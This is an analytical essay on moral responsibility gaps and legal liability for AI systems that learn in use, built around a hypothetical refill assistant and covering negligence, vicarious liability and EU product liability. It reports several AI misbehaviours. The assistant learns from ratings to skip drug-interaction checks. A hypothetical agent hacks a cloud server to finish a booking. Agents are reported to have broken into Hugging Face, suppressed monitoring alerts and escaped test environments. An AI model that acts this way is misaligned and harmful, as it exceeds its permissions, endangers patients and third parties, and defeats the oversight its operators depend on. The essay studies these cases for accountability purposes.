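Most of the first reports became public in late 2024 and covered a period that had begun in the summer of 2023. Platforms update their recommender systems constantly, so the systems described had since changed many times. The reports are more useful as evidence of whether a platform had a working process for finding and reducing risks than as descriptions of its current system.

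Unlike New York's law, the Digital Services Act makes it clear who must be audited, because the European Commission designates the platforms and publishes their names. The Commission can also fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. A law requiring audits of AI systems that learn in use would need a similar public list, since otherwise each provider could decide for itself that its assistant was not covered.

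## Whether anyone is morally responsible for learned behaviour

The staff who rated the fast refills did not know they were teaching the assistant, and the provider's engineers did not know what it had learned. If ignorance excuses all of them, nobody is morally responsible for the patient's injury, and the case leaves a responsibility gap. Philosophers disagree about whether learning systems create such gaps and, if so, how often.

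### Matthias's argument

The debate began in 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines upset the usual way of assigning responsibility. Normally the operator answers for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer answers for one that does not. The argument against applying this to learning machines runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between different actions.
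2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so its maker and operator cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. The machine cannot bear responsibility itself.
4. Therefore, some of the harms such machines cause have no responsible person.

Matthias largely assumes the premise about the machine, and adds that society will not give these machines up because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

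In one of Matthias's examples, a Mars rover keeps records that closely resemble stored lessons. It saves an image of each stretch of ground it crosses, with an estimate of how easy the crossing was, and uses these records to choose later routes. The rover then drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover gathered the decisive information while on Mars. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a child.

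The premise about prediction and control is the weakest. A maker may be unable to predict a particular lesson but well able to predict the kind of lesson. Nobody at the refill assistant's provider could have foretold the wording of lesson 412, but an assistant that learns from ratings for quick service has an obvious reason to skip slow checks. (Negligence law has its own test of foreseeability.)

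Matthias also accepts that people can inspect and correct a system whose knowledge consists of explicit symbols, whereas they can only infer a neural network's knowledge from its behaviour. The refill shortcut was stored in the memory as an English sentence for three weeks, so the provider had more control over it than his argument allows. The argument is stronger for tendencies held in a model's weights and for the memories in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, which made agents less safe although no single entry looked wrong.

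### Four gaps instead of one

Matthias was writing about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that blame is only one of four kinds of responsibility that can be missing. The last two columns of the table apply their division to the refill case.

| Gap | What is missing | In the refill case | What could narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
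| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone involved can plead ignorance | Curation, since a person who has approved a lesson cannot say they never saw it |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | The patient's doctor cannot say why the check did not happen | Records of the lesson, its source and its use |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to a forum such as a court or parliament | A regulator that allowed the assistant cannot explain what went wrong | The same records, if the regulator can obtain them |
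| Active responsibility | People who know they have a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to do so | Nobody thinks that reading the memory is their job | Curation duties that somebody assigns before release |

Records help most with the two kinds of accountability. They cannot make a blameless person blameworthy, and a very good audit trail might show that everyone had a fair excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that a few experts may come to understand a system only after the harm, and that this does not mean anyone could have prevented the harm.

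Curating the lessons a system has learned can narrow the culpability gap because it gives someone the knowledge and control that Matthias thought were missing. But the curator needs enough time to read the lessons and the power to reject them. Clearer job descriptions would close only part of the gap in active responsibility, since some people know their duty but lack the training or motivation to carry it out.

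### Releasing a system that nobody can predict

An obvious reply to Matthias is that somebody chose to release the machine. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who releases an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate or reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. The engineer's inability to predict exactly what the vehicle would do is no excuse, because releasing it in that state was careless. Königs concludes that a responsibility gap can arise only when the harm did not result from carelessness or malice. Anyone who believes in such gaps must therefore describe conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but becomes blameless because the machine is autonomous, and Königs thinks nobody has done so.

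This reply works well against the refill assistant's provider, which let the software save lessons about medical steps without anyone reading them, but less well against a careful company. Suppose clinicians had reviewed every lesson affecting treatment and testers had looked for skipped checks, but dozens of individually harmless lessons about finishing requests had together made the assistant less cautious. The provider would still have taken a risk by releasing it, as every company that sells a medical product does.

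The philosophers Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, would compare harm from learned behaviour to the collapse of a bridge whose builders took all reasonable precautions. In their view, nobody is to blame, and society can accept that if the risk was as low as technology allowed and each person's exposure was as small as possible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas people still dispute what it means for AI. They also worry that technical experts would set the standard for their own work.

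These are good reasons to involve patients and regulators in setting the standard, but they do not show that a standard is impossible. A provider can already compare its agent's behaviour with and without its memory, and one that never tries this has a poor excuse. That leaves a responsibility gap only for harm that reasonable testing and review would have missed. Such gaps are probably real but much rarer than Matthias suggests.

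Blaming the provider for the release also means blaming it for taking a risk. Another provider that released the same design would be just as careless, even if, by luck, its assistant never learned anything dangerous and injured no patient.

### Taking on responsibility in advance

People can also accept responsibility for harm that is not their fault. Nyholm and Lang propose this for medical AI whose workings nobody can fully explain. They think such systems create responsibility gaps, but that using them is permissible if the people and organisations involved voluntarily take on some moral responsibility for things they are not strictly to blame for. For example, the refill assistant's provider could promise before the first sale to investigate any injury, explain it to the patient, apologise and put things right, whatever the assistant turns out to have learned.

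A promise of this kind would greatly help the patient, who probably wants an explanation and an apology at least as much as a culprit. But it is voluntary, and careful companies are the most likely to make it. A less scrupulous provider could write a contract that makes the clinic responsible for a memory it cannot inspect. Companies that accept responsibility after the harm, as Microsoft did over Tay, are easier to find.

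Santoni de Sio and Mecacci support a condition that would rule out empty promises. For each important action of the system, at least one person involved in its design or use should understand what the system can and cannot do, and should also know that others may rightly hold them to account for it. In the refill case, the engineers understood how the assistant learned but apparently did not see clinical safety as their concern, while the clinicians cared about safety but did not know that the assistant was learning from ratings. (Strict liability, by contrast, does not depend on volunteers.)

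### The older problem of many hands

Long before machine learning, political theorists described the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that bureaucracies and companies created culpability gaps without AI. *Responsibility gaps and technology* goes further and attributes the problem to how people think about responsibility, not to advanced technology.

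Königs treats many hands as a separate problem from machine autonomy, and the example of the imagined engineer isolates the second problem. The engineer designs, builds and operates the vehicle alone, so any remaining difficulty must come from the vehicle's autonomy. We can change the refill case in the same way. Suppose one person had written the memory software, run the clinic, rated the requests and never looked at the saved lessons. Hardly anyone would hesitate to blame that person. Most of the difficulty in the original case therefore comes from dividing the work between the provider, the clinic and the staff, and comparatively little comes from the assistant's learning.

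But learning makes the old problem worse, because it adds people who don't know they are contributing. A clerk who stamps a form at least knows that the form exists, while the receptionist who gave five stars did not know the system would learn from the rating. Matthias similarly argues that the designer of a machine that learns in use transfers part of the control over it to its surroundings, including possibly many users.

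The distinction matters in practice because the problem of many hands is partly organisational. A company can reduce it by deciding who approves lessons and who investigates complaints, but this will not make the system's behaviour more predictable. That requires limits on what the system may learn.

### Gaps that may be worth accepting

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A tragic choice is one in which every option sacrifices a real moral obligation, as when a doctor has two dying patients and can save only one. People who make such choices suffer for it, and others often blame them unfairly. A machine does not suffer, so delegating the choice to it could spare people that burden. This works only if nobody insists on finding a human to blame.

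Danaher considers an objection from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci that hospital managers who let a machine allocate scarce resources remain as responsible as if they had decided themselves. Danaher replies that delegating can be the right decision even if the result is painful, much as two parties can be right to accept an arbitrator. Danaher also doubts that anyone should be blamed for the outcome of a tragic choice.

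This is fairly convincing for the cases it covers, but Danaher limits it to tragic choices and to reliable systems that take the competing values into account. The refill case meets neither condition, because waiting for a drug-interaction check was plainly right and the assistant had learned to disregard the check.

Systems that learn in use raise a further difficulty, because managers judge a system's reliability when they delegate to it, and it may change afterwards. If an assistant that allocates hospital beds learned from complaints to favour the patients who complain most, the original decision to trust it would no longer justify its choices. Danaher acknowledges that companies might pass off ordinary failures as tragic choices to escape responsibility, and wants open discussion before anyone delegates.

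### The moral crumple zone

When responsibility is unclear, blame may fall on whoever was nearest. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of a human operator who had little control over it.

Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Early news reports blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps they should have left running. But the control room did not directly display the cooling-water level in a crucial tank, and managers had tolerated trouble in a clogged pipe for weeks. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to recognise her. The car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The press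 soon turned its attention to the safety driver, whom prosecutors later charged. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Uber and the Arizona authorities that had encouraged such tests also deserve some of the blame.

The receptionist in the refill example could easily receive the same treatment. "Staff taught the assistant to skip safety checks" would correctly describe a cause of the harm, but it would be a very unfair way to assign blame. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that helping to cause a harm is not enough for moral responsibility, and that singling out the nearest person can be scapegoating. The receptionist would deserve some blame if the clinic had explained that ratings teach the assistant and the screen had shown that no check took place. Without that information, a high rating for a quick refill was a reasonable answer to the question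 on the screen.

A careless audit trail could make this worse. If the record of lesson 412 lists three staff accounts under "feedback" and only "automatic" under "admission", it identifies only the people with the least control. The record should also name whoever at the provider decided that ratings would become lessons without review.

Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has investigated properly. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault rather than the technicians. A clinic and a provider would therefore be wise to say little about individual staff until someone has examined the memory.

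Adding a human approver does not necessarily help. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that companies often use a required review step to protect themselves from liability. A reviewer has real control only if they have an explanation of what the agent proposes, enough time to judge it and the technical power to stop it.

One cited example is an outage in December 2025, when Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt a live system instead of repairing a fault. Amazon called this "user error" because an engineer's permissions were too broad. They may well have been, but Amazon had also not applied its rule that two people must approve such changes to the agent, and that was not the engineer's decision.

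### Could the AI system itself answer for the harm?

If no person can fairly be blamed for a harm, perhaps the AI system should be. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) propose giving some AI agents legal obligations without first settling whether they are conscious. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can divide up as needed, so an agent could be subject to sanctions without having the right to vote.

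One proposal is modelled on maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused when the owner is out of reach. In its example, an AI agent earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If the agent harmed someone, a court could seize its operating funds or "arrest" its software.

Porter and colleagues take the more common view that today's AI systems are not moral agents, because they lack something that responsibility requires, such as consciousness or understanding. They warn that talk of transferring moral duties to machines could help people avoid their own. Medsker and Virmani describe how Air Canada tried something similar after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this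 in 2024 and awarded the customer 812 Canadian dollars.

The comparison with ships also has limits. The forced sale of a ship hurts its owner, who therefore has a reason to keep it safe. Software is easy to copy, so a provider whose assistant was under arrest could start another copy the same day. If the assistant had to hold money of its own, the provider would probably decide how much, and would have an incentive to keep the sum small.

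A sanction would mean little to the assistant itself. Deleting the shortcut would make it safer, but that is a repair, not a punishment. If the assistant learned from penalties, a fine would work like another rating, and the assistant might learn to avoid whatever triggered the fine without becoming safer. The proposal makes most sense for agents that have no owner. The refill assistant has a known provider, which can explain itself, apologise and change how the assistant learns.

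## Negligence and responsibility for another's acts

A court can make the refill assistant's provider or the clinic compensate the patient even if there is a moral responsibility gap, because it doesn't have to decide whether anyone there deserves moral blame. The most general route is a negligence claim. Negligence matters to the patient because the provider's contract is with the clinic, and outsiders generally can't enforce a contract. The patient must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of damage. Courts in England, Singapore and the United States apply broadly the same test.

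### Duty and breach

Clinicians owe their patients a duty of care whatever tools they use, so duty is easy to establish against the clinic. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that software developers normally have duties to make reliable software and to tell users how to use it reliably. The AI provider might still object that it has never dealt with the patient.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asked more than 20 legal experts, including employees of Google, Meta and OpenAI, to discuss such questions. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) records their concern that an AI company could owe a duty to the whole world. This concern is reasonable for strangers whom an agent harms indirectly, but much weaker for a patient, since the refill assistant's purpose is to handle patients' medicines.

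The Singapore group tested the law on an invented case. Alice tells her personal assistant, an AI agent, to ask her before doing anything sensitive. It has to book a popular class at midnight, but the file with her card details is unavailable because the cloud company that stores it is doing maintenance. The agent reasons that Alice is asleep and the class will soon fill up, so it hacks the cloud company's servers. The break-in exposes strangers' documents, and some of those strangers lose money to identity thieves.

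The middle column of the table lists some of the precautions the group thought reasonable, and the last column has suggested equivalents for the refill assistant.

| Party | Precautions in Alice's case | Equivalent for the refill assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions, and disclose the limits of its safeguards | Test whether stored lessons can override safety instructions, and tell providers the results |
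| System provider | Test whether the agent obeys, and give users ways to oversee it | Test the assistant with its memory, and let the clinic read and reject lessons |
| User or deployer | Write safeguards into the instructions, and watch what the agent does | Forbid approvals without an interaction check, and inspect a sample of refills |

The group doubted that ordinary users like Alice could watch an agent constantly. A clinic, as a professional user, has less of an excuse, but it can act only on what it knows. Herbosch argues that a deployer's duty should grow with the information it has. If the provider never explained that the assistant learns from ratings, it probably breached its own duty to give adequate instructions. A general warning that the assistant "may behave unexpectedly" would be a poor substitute because it doesn't tell the clinic what to do. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based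 Classification* (2025), a policy brief, goes further and proposes shifting liability towards developers as users lose control, the approach British law takes to self-driving cars.

How much care is reasonable? American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

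where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clinic where nobody reviews lessons has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a learned shortcut causing a $500,000 injury. The expected loss is $500 a year. If a pharmacist's review costs $200 a year and prevents 90 per cent of such injuries, it saves $450, so leaving it out is negligent. A second reviewer at the same price could save at most the remaining $50, so the clinic can do without one. Some patients would still suffer injuries, and negligence law would give them nothing.

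Courts rarely have figures this neat, and nobody has good estimates of how often learned shortcuts injure people. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, a group of English legal experts concluded that professionals may also be negligent for failing to use AI when a competent colleague would have.

### Would more care have prevented the injury?

Replaying the refill request can show that the shortcut caused the approval. For a negligence claim, the patient must also show that the defendant's carelessness caused the injury, which depends on what would have happened if the defendant had been careful.

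Suppose the provider breached its duty by failing to have anyone review the lesson, and that the replay's figure of 0.93 is the probability that the approval would not have happened without the lesson. If a reviewer had an 80 per cent chance of rejecting the lesson, the chance that a review would have prevented the injury is 0.8 × 0.93, or about 0.74. That is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the patient wins. If the reviewer had only a 50 per cent chance of rejecting it, the figure falls to about 0.47 and the patient loses, even if everyone agrees that the lesson caused the approval.

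Some courts soften this result with the loss-of-chance doctrine, under which the patient could recover about 47 per cent of the damages. Herbosch, who favours extending such approaches to AI, reports that American courts apply the doctrine mainly in medical malpractice cases. In 2005 the House of Lords refused to apply it to an English medical negligence claim for personal injury.

Some members of the Singapore group thought it nearly impossible for a claimant to find out what went wrong inside a trained model, while others thought courts could handle the evidence as they do in other technical disputes. The first view is more convincing for habits held in a model's weights than for stored lessons, which a judge can read if the company kept them.

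The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of English experts, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, in July 2026. The statement isn't binding, but it is likely to influence judges. The taskforce thinks existing law can deal with most AI harms, although the Law Gazette reports that it warned of "liability gaps" where claimants cannot prove causation.

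The provider might argue that the clinic's carelessness was the real cause. Herbosch thinks this argument will rarely clear a developer of liability in the United States, where making someone else's negligence possible can itself be negligent. In that case, both the provider and the clinic could be liable.

The patient can easily show damage because the injury was physical. The 60 other people whose requests retrieved the lesson generally have no claim if they were not harmed, although the provider was just as careless towards them. Negligence law is also less useful to the young applicants refused by the bank's lending program, because courts often restrict claims for purely financial loss. They would do better under discrimination law, if it protects them.

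### What must the defendant have foreseen?

It is usually enough for the patient to prove that a reasonable person would have foreseen the kind of harm, even if nobody could have predicted lesson 412 or the way it led to that harm. The classic case is *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, which the House of Lords decided in 1963. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole while an eight-year-old boy was playing there, the paraffin vapour exploded, and he was severely burned. He won because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

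The rule makes sense because foreseeability helps determine whether someone should have taken precautions. Guarding the manhole would have prevented both an ordinary burn and the explosion. If the exact path to the harm mattered, almost any defendant could escape liability by describing the accident in enough detail.

In the refill case, the interaction check exists to prevent this kind of injury, so the provider would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. The model developer is further removed from the injury, and the English experts think that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm from products that others build on those models.

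Herbosch relies on this rule to argue that negligence law can deal with AI better than many scholars claim. But Herbosch assumes that today's systems are "weak" AI, built for specific tasks and causing predictable kinds of harm, and accepts that more general systems could cause harm of a kind nobody expected. This exception matters more as companies sell agents that can browse the web, run code and spend money. It might also apply to an office agent that gradually develops skills for work it wasn't bought to do.

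*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) takes the opposing view, that an AI system's independent decisions hide what the people behind it intended or could foresee. In its example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction, and nobody can sue the agents. The example works for copyright, where liability can depend on deliberate copying, knowledge or the ability to supervise, but an injured patient suing for negligence need not prove that anyone intended the harm or knew of it.

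The two sides are also closer than they first appear. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to treat a system's goals, predictions and safety features as evidence of the choices people made. A court could already do that in a negligence case, for example by examining the decision to have the system learn from staff ratings. Herbosch wants developers to be strictly liable for much of the harm their agents cause.

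The Singapore group found Alice's case harder. Some members thought hacking was so extreme for a personal assistant that the losses might be too remote. Others replied that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so even unforeseeable behavior should count as foreseeable. Taken literally, that reply removes foreseeability as a limit and would make companies liable for almost anything. A better answer is that particular kinds of harm become foreseeable as evidence of them accumulates. Two months after the paper appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials. A company that released Alice's agent today could hardly claim that nobody had imagined an agent hacking a third party to finish a task.

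According to the English statement, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, a developer or deployer is highly likely to be liable for harm an AI system causes autonomously "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". That wording concerns the foreseeability of the system's acts, not of the resulting harm. Read strictly, it would make it easier for defendants to avoid liability, because an agent can cause a familiar injury by doing something new.

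### When monitoring proves that a company knew

Suppose the provider's dashboard shows on 20 March that the assistant is skipping the interaction check on 72 per cent of urgent refills. Nobody acts, and on 2 April an unchecked refill injures the patient. In many countries, the patient's lawyers can obtain that record before trial and use it as evidence of notice, meaning that the provider knew of the danger or had clear warning of it. The provider would then have to explain why nobody responded. A provider that never measured skipped checks has no such record to hand over, so providers' lawyers may see monitoring as a way of producing evidence for the other side.

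Recent lawsuits show why they might worry. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI for negligence and on other grounds. They partly blamed ChatGPT's persistent memory, which they said had stored intimate details and encouraged their son to depend on the chatbot. They also alleged that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but nobody had intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility, blaming misuse of the product and saying ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The memory in that case held facts about a user rather than lessons from past tasks, but the parents' argument about the flags would apply equally to an ignored alarm at the refill assistant's provider.

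Other families have brought similar suits. In one, the estate of a woman whose son killed her alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. She had never used the chatbot, so the case also raises the question of how far a developer's duty extends beyond its users.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of agents escaping their test environment. Bonta therefore faults OpenAI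 both for problems it found and for signs it allegedly failed to notice, and a company that stopped looking for such problems would avoid only the first criticism.

The state is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition, not negligence. It wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, impose penalties and take any profits from the practices it objects to. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about enforcement, but the danger looks more foreseeable if every major lab has identified it.

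A company that prefers not to look at what its system has learned can still be negligent, mainly because negligence depends on what the company should have known as well as what it did know. The provider could have read the refill shortcut at any time. Failing to look can also itself be a breach. The Singapore paper lists failure to monitor or test an agent periodically among the errors a deployer might make. Herbosch points out that a company without performance records will struggle to show that it was careful, and considers these records especially important for agents that keep learning. Where a claim requires actual knowledge, courts may treat deliberate ignorance as equivalent. The EU AI Act will separately require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them.

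Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant can't use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove negligence. The provider therefore doesn't need to delay deleting the shortcut for fear that the deletion will be used as evidence of fault. The rule does not exclude the dashboard reading from 20 March.

Providers still have some incentive not to look for dangers, particularly in the United States. Juries there can award punitive damages on top of compensation, often for conscious disregard of a serious risk, and a warning that managers read and ignored is strong evidence of such disregard. A provider is therefore in the worst position if it measures a danger and does nothing about it.

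### Employees, agents and animals

If the patient cannot prove that anyone was careless, they might try to make someone pay for the assistant's conduct as if it were a person's. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them carefully. Comparing the assistant to an employee is attractive because it learned its shortcut on the job, as a new clerk might pick up a bad habit that colleagues praise.

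But vicarious liability makes an employer pay for someone else's legal wrong. An AI system is not a legal person and owes nobody a duty of care, so it cannot commit a legal wrong. Herbosch considers talk of vicarious liability for AI misplaced. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the English experts also rejected it for the system itself, but accepted that an employer could be liable for an employee's negligent use of AI. That liability would not help the patient much, because the receptionist was probably not negligent. It is also unclear who the assistant's employer would be, because the clinic gives it work but the provider controls how it learns.

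The patient may have a better argument against the clinic in English law. Some organisations have a non-delegable duty, so they can hand over the work but remain responsible for whether it is done carefully. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports that healthcare organisations may remain liable for AI harm on this basis. A court would still have to decide what counts as carelessness when software does the work. It could ask whether a clinician who approved the same refill without a check would have been negligent.

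The law of agency concerns people who act for others, such as a broker who buys shares for a client. A deal that the broker had authority to make normally binds the client. Agency law works better for contracts than for injuries, but learning systems cause problems even with contracts. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case from 2020, trading software sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a technical failure. The court had to decide whether the seller had known that the other side was making a mistake. Most of the judges looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software. For the refill assistant, that test would examine what the engineers knew before release, months before the assistant saved its shortcut. The dissenting judge asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought, an approach that suits software that changes after its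 programmers have finished.

An assistant that has learned a bad habit is perhaps most like a dog that has started to bite. In common law countries, the owner of a domestic animal is typically liable if they were at fault or knew it was dangerous, while the keeper of a wild animal can be strictly liable from the start. The Solicitors Journal suggests that a predictable, low-risk tool resembles a domestic animal and that a highly autonomous agent with broad permissions is closer to a wild one.

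This comparison is useful because a habit can develop after the owner acquires the animal, and the owner's responsibility changes once they know about it. If the clinic had seen the 20 March figures and kept using the assistant, few people would accept that it was merely unlucky. But the provider can read the assistant's memory and delete the habit, which a dog's owner can't do, so it would be too generous to let the provider wait for the first harm before acting. A shortcut found at one clinic is also a warning about the others, whereas an owner can learn little about other dogs from one dog's habit.

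The law also classifies animals as wild or domestic by species, which does not change, but an agent can acquire new skills and permissions until it no longer resembles the product the customer bought. The animal comparison is therefore useful for thinking about notice but would make a poor rule if courts adopted all of it.

A legislature could avoid these difficulties by stating who is responsible for an AI system's acts. Mukherjee and Chang point out that Roman law did something similar. Slaves had no legal personality, but people who traded with them could sue the master, for the full amount if the master had ordered the deal and otherwise up to the value of the fund the slave managed.

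### California's statute and the federal bills

California took a smaller step with Civil Code section 1714.46 (AB 316), which since January 2026 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The refill assistant's provider could not avoid liability simply by arguing that the assistant had taught itself the shortcut.

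The statute does not make the provider liable, however. The patient would still have to prove negligence under California's general rule, which the Legislature summarises as responsibility for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault, so a provider might bring back the same defence by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what the assistant would learn. The best reading is that this argument can succeed only if the kind of harm was unforeseeable, because otherwise the statute would have very little effect in cases about learned behaviour.

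Two bills in the US Congress would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue developers in federal court on grounds that include careless design and inadequate warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their products, provided that the developers publish certain technical information. The refill assistant shows a difficulty with this second approach, because a doctor who checks an AI system's advice can catch some of its mistakes, but no doctor looks at a refill that the assistant approves alone. Congress appears to have enacted neither bill, and both will lapse if they are not law when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

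### The liability directive that the EU withdrew

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims under national law. It would have made two parts of these claims easier, but claimants would still have had to prove fault.

Under Article 3 of the proposal, a court could have ordered the provider or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty of care. Under Article 4, the court would have presumed a causal link between the defendant's breach of duty and the system's behaviour if three conditions were met. The patient would have had to prove that the defendant had breached a legal duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, and that the system's output, or its failure to produce one, had caused the injury. It also had to be reasonably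 likely that the breach had influenced what the system did. The defendant could still have disproved the link. For high-risk systems, the presumption would not have applied if the defendant showed that the patient could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the link.

This would have helped with the weakest part of the refill case. If the provider had unlawfully failed to make human oversight possible, it would have had to show that a review would have made no difference, so the patient would not have lost merely because nobody knew whether a reviewer would have spotted the shortcut. Herbosch adds that shifting the burden of proof gives companies a reason to keep good records, since they may need them to defend themselves.

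The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The European Parliament returned to the dispute on 22 October 2026, during a debate on global rules for AI. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the Socialist member Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a liability law that also covers the testing and development of AI, and argued that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes. That comparison fits product liability better than the withdrawn directive, under which claimants would still have had to prove fault.

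Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who had led Parliament's work on the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, replied that the Act already gives the EU a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had also said repeatedly that the Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. But Axel Voss, also on the centre-right, was among the members who had publicly pointed to gaps in the law.

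Kokalari's point about timing is reasonable, because once the Act's duties apply, they will give courts a clearer standard of care. But the Act works mainly through regulators and fines, and it gives injured people no general right to compensation. The missing directive matters most for claims outside product liability, such as a patient's claim against a clinic that used the assistant carelessly.

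## Product liability for systems that continue to learn

If the patient can't prove that anyone was careless, they can still bring a claim against the manufacturer under EU product liability law. The law makes manufacturers strictly liable, so the patient has to prove only that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

The EU has had a product liability law since 1985, but lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. Its replacement, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), has express rules for software and for products that continue to learn. It applies to products first supplied in the EU after 9 December 2026. Suppose the refill assistant went on sale in January 2027, saved its shortcut on 12 March and approved the harmful refill on 2 April.

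Older products generally stay under the old law. But Product Law Perspective, a law-firm blog, notes that a later substantial modification can bring them under the new rules, because the Directive then treats them as new.

### Software as a product

Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product. Under Recital 13, this applies whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, so an assistant hosted by its provider is a product. The same recital treats the provider of an AI system, as defined in the AI Act, as its manufacturer. A company that sells someone else's assistant under its own name is also a manufacturer, and the developer of the underlying language model can be liable for a defective component if the model made the assistant unsafe.

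The clinic isn't a manufacturer merely because it uses the assistant, but it could become one by building its own, since the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use.

The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If volunteers had written the assistant's memory software and given it away, the patient could not claim against them, but the provider that built it into a commercial product would be liable for its defects.

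### When learned behaviour is a defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large may expect, not by what this clinic or this patient expected. They must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after it is on the market (Article 7(2)(c)).

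According to Recital 32, people can legitimately expect manufacturers to design software so that it doesn't behave dangerously. A manufacturer that gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should therefore remain liable for behaviour that causes harm.

Taken alone, that sentence would make the provider liable for nearly any harm that followed from learning. But Article 7 makes learning only one of several circumstances to consider, and recitals don't bind courts. The *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government's bill to implement the Directive, is milder. Its explanatory notes treat a design that can develop unexpected or dangerous behaviour as one factor in deciding whether a product is defective. This is probably right. If the assistant learned to send reminders earlier in the day and a patient tripped while reaching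 for the phone, the unexpected behaviour would have led to an injury, but the assistant would not be unsafe. The recital does rule out the excuse that nobody wrote or predicted the behaviour.

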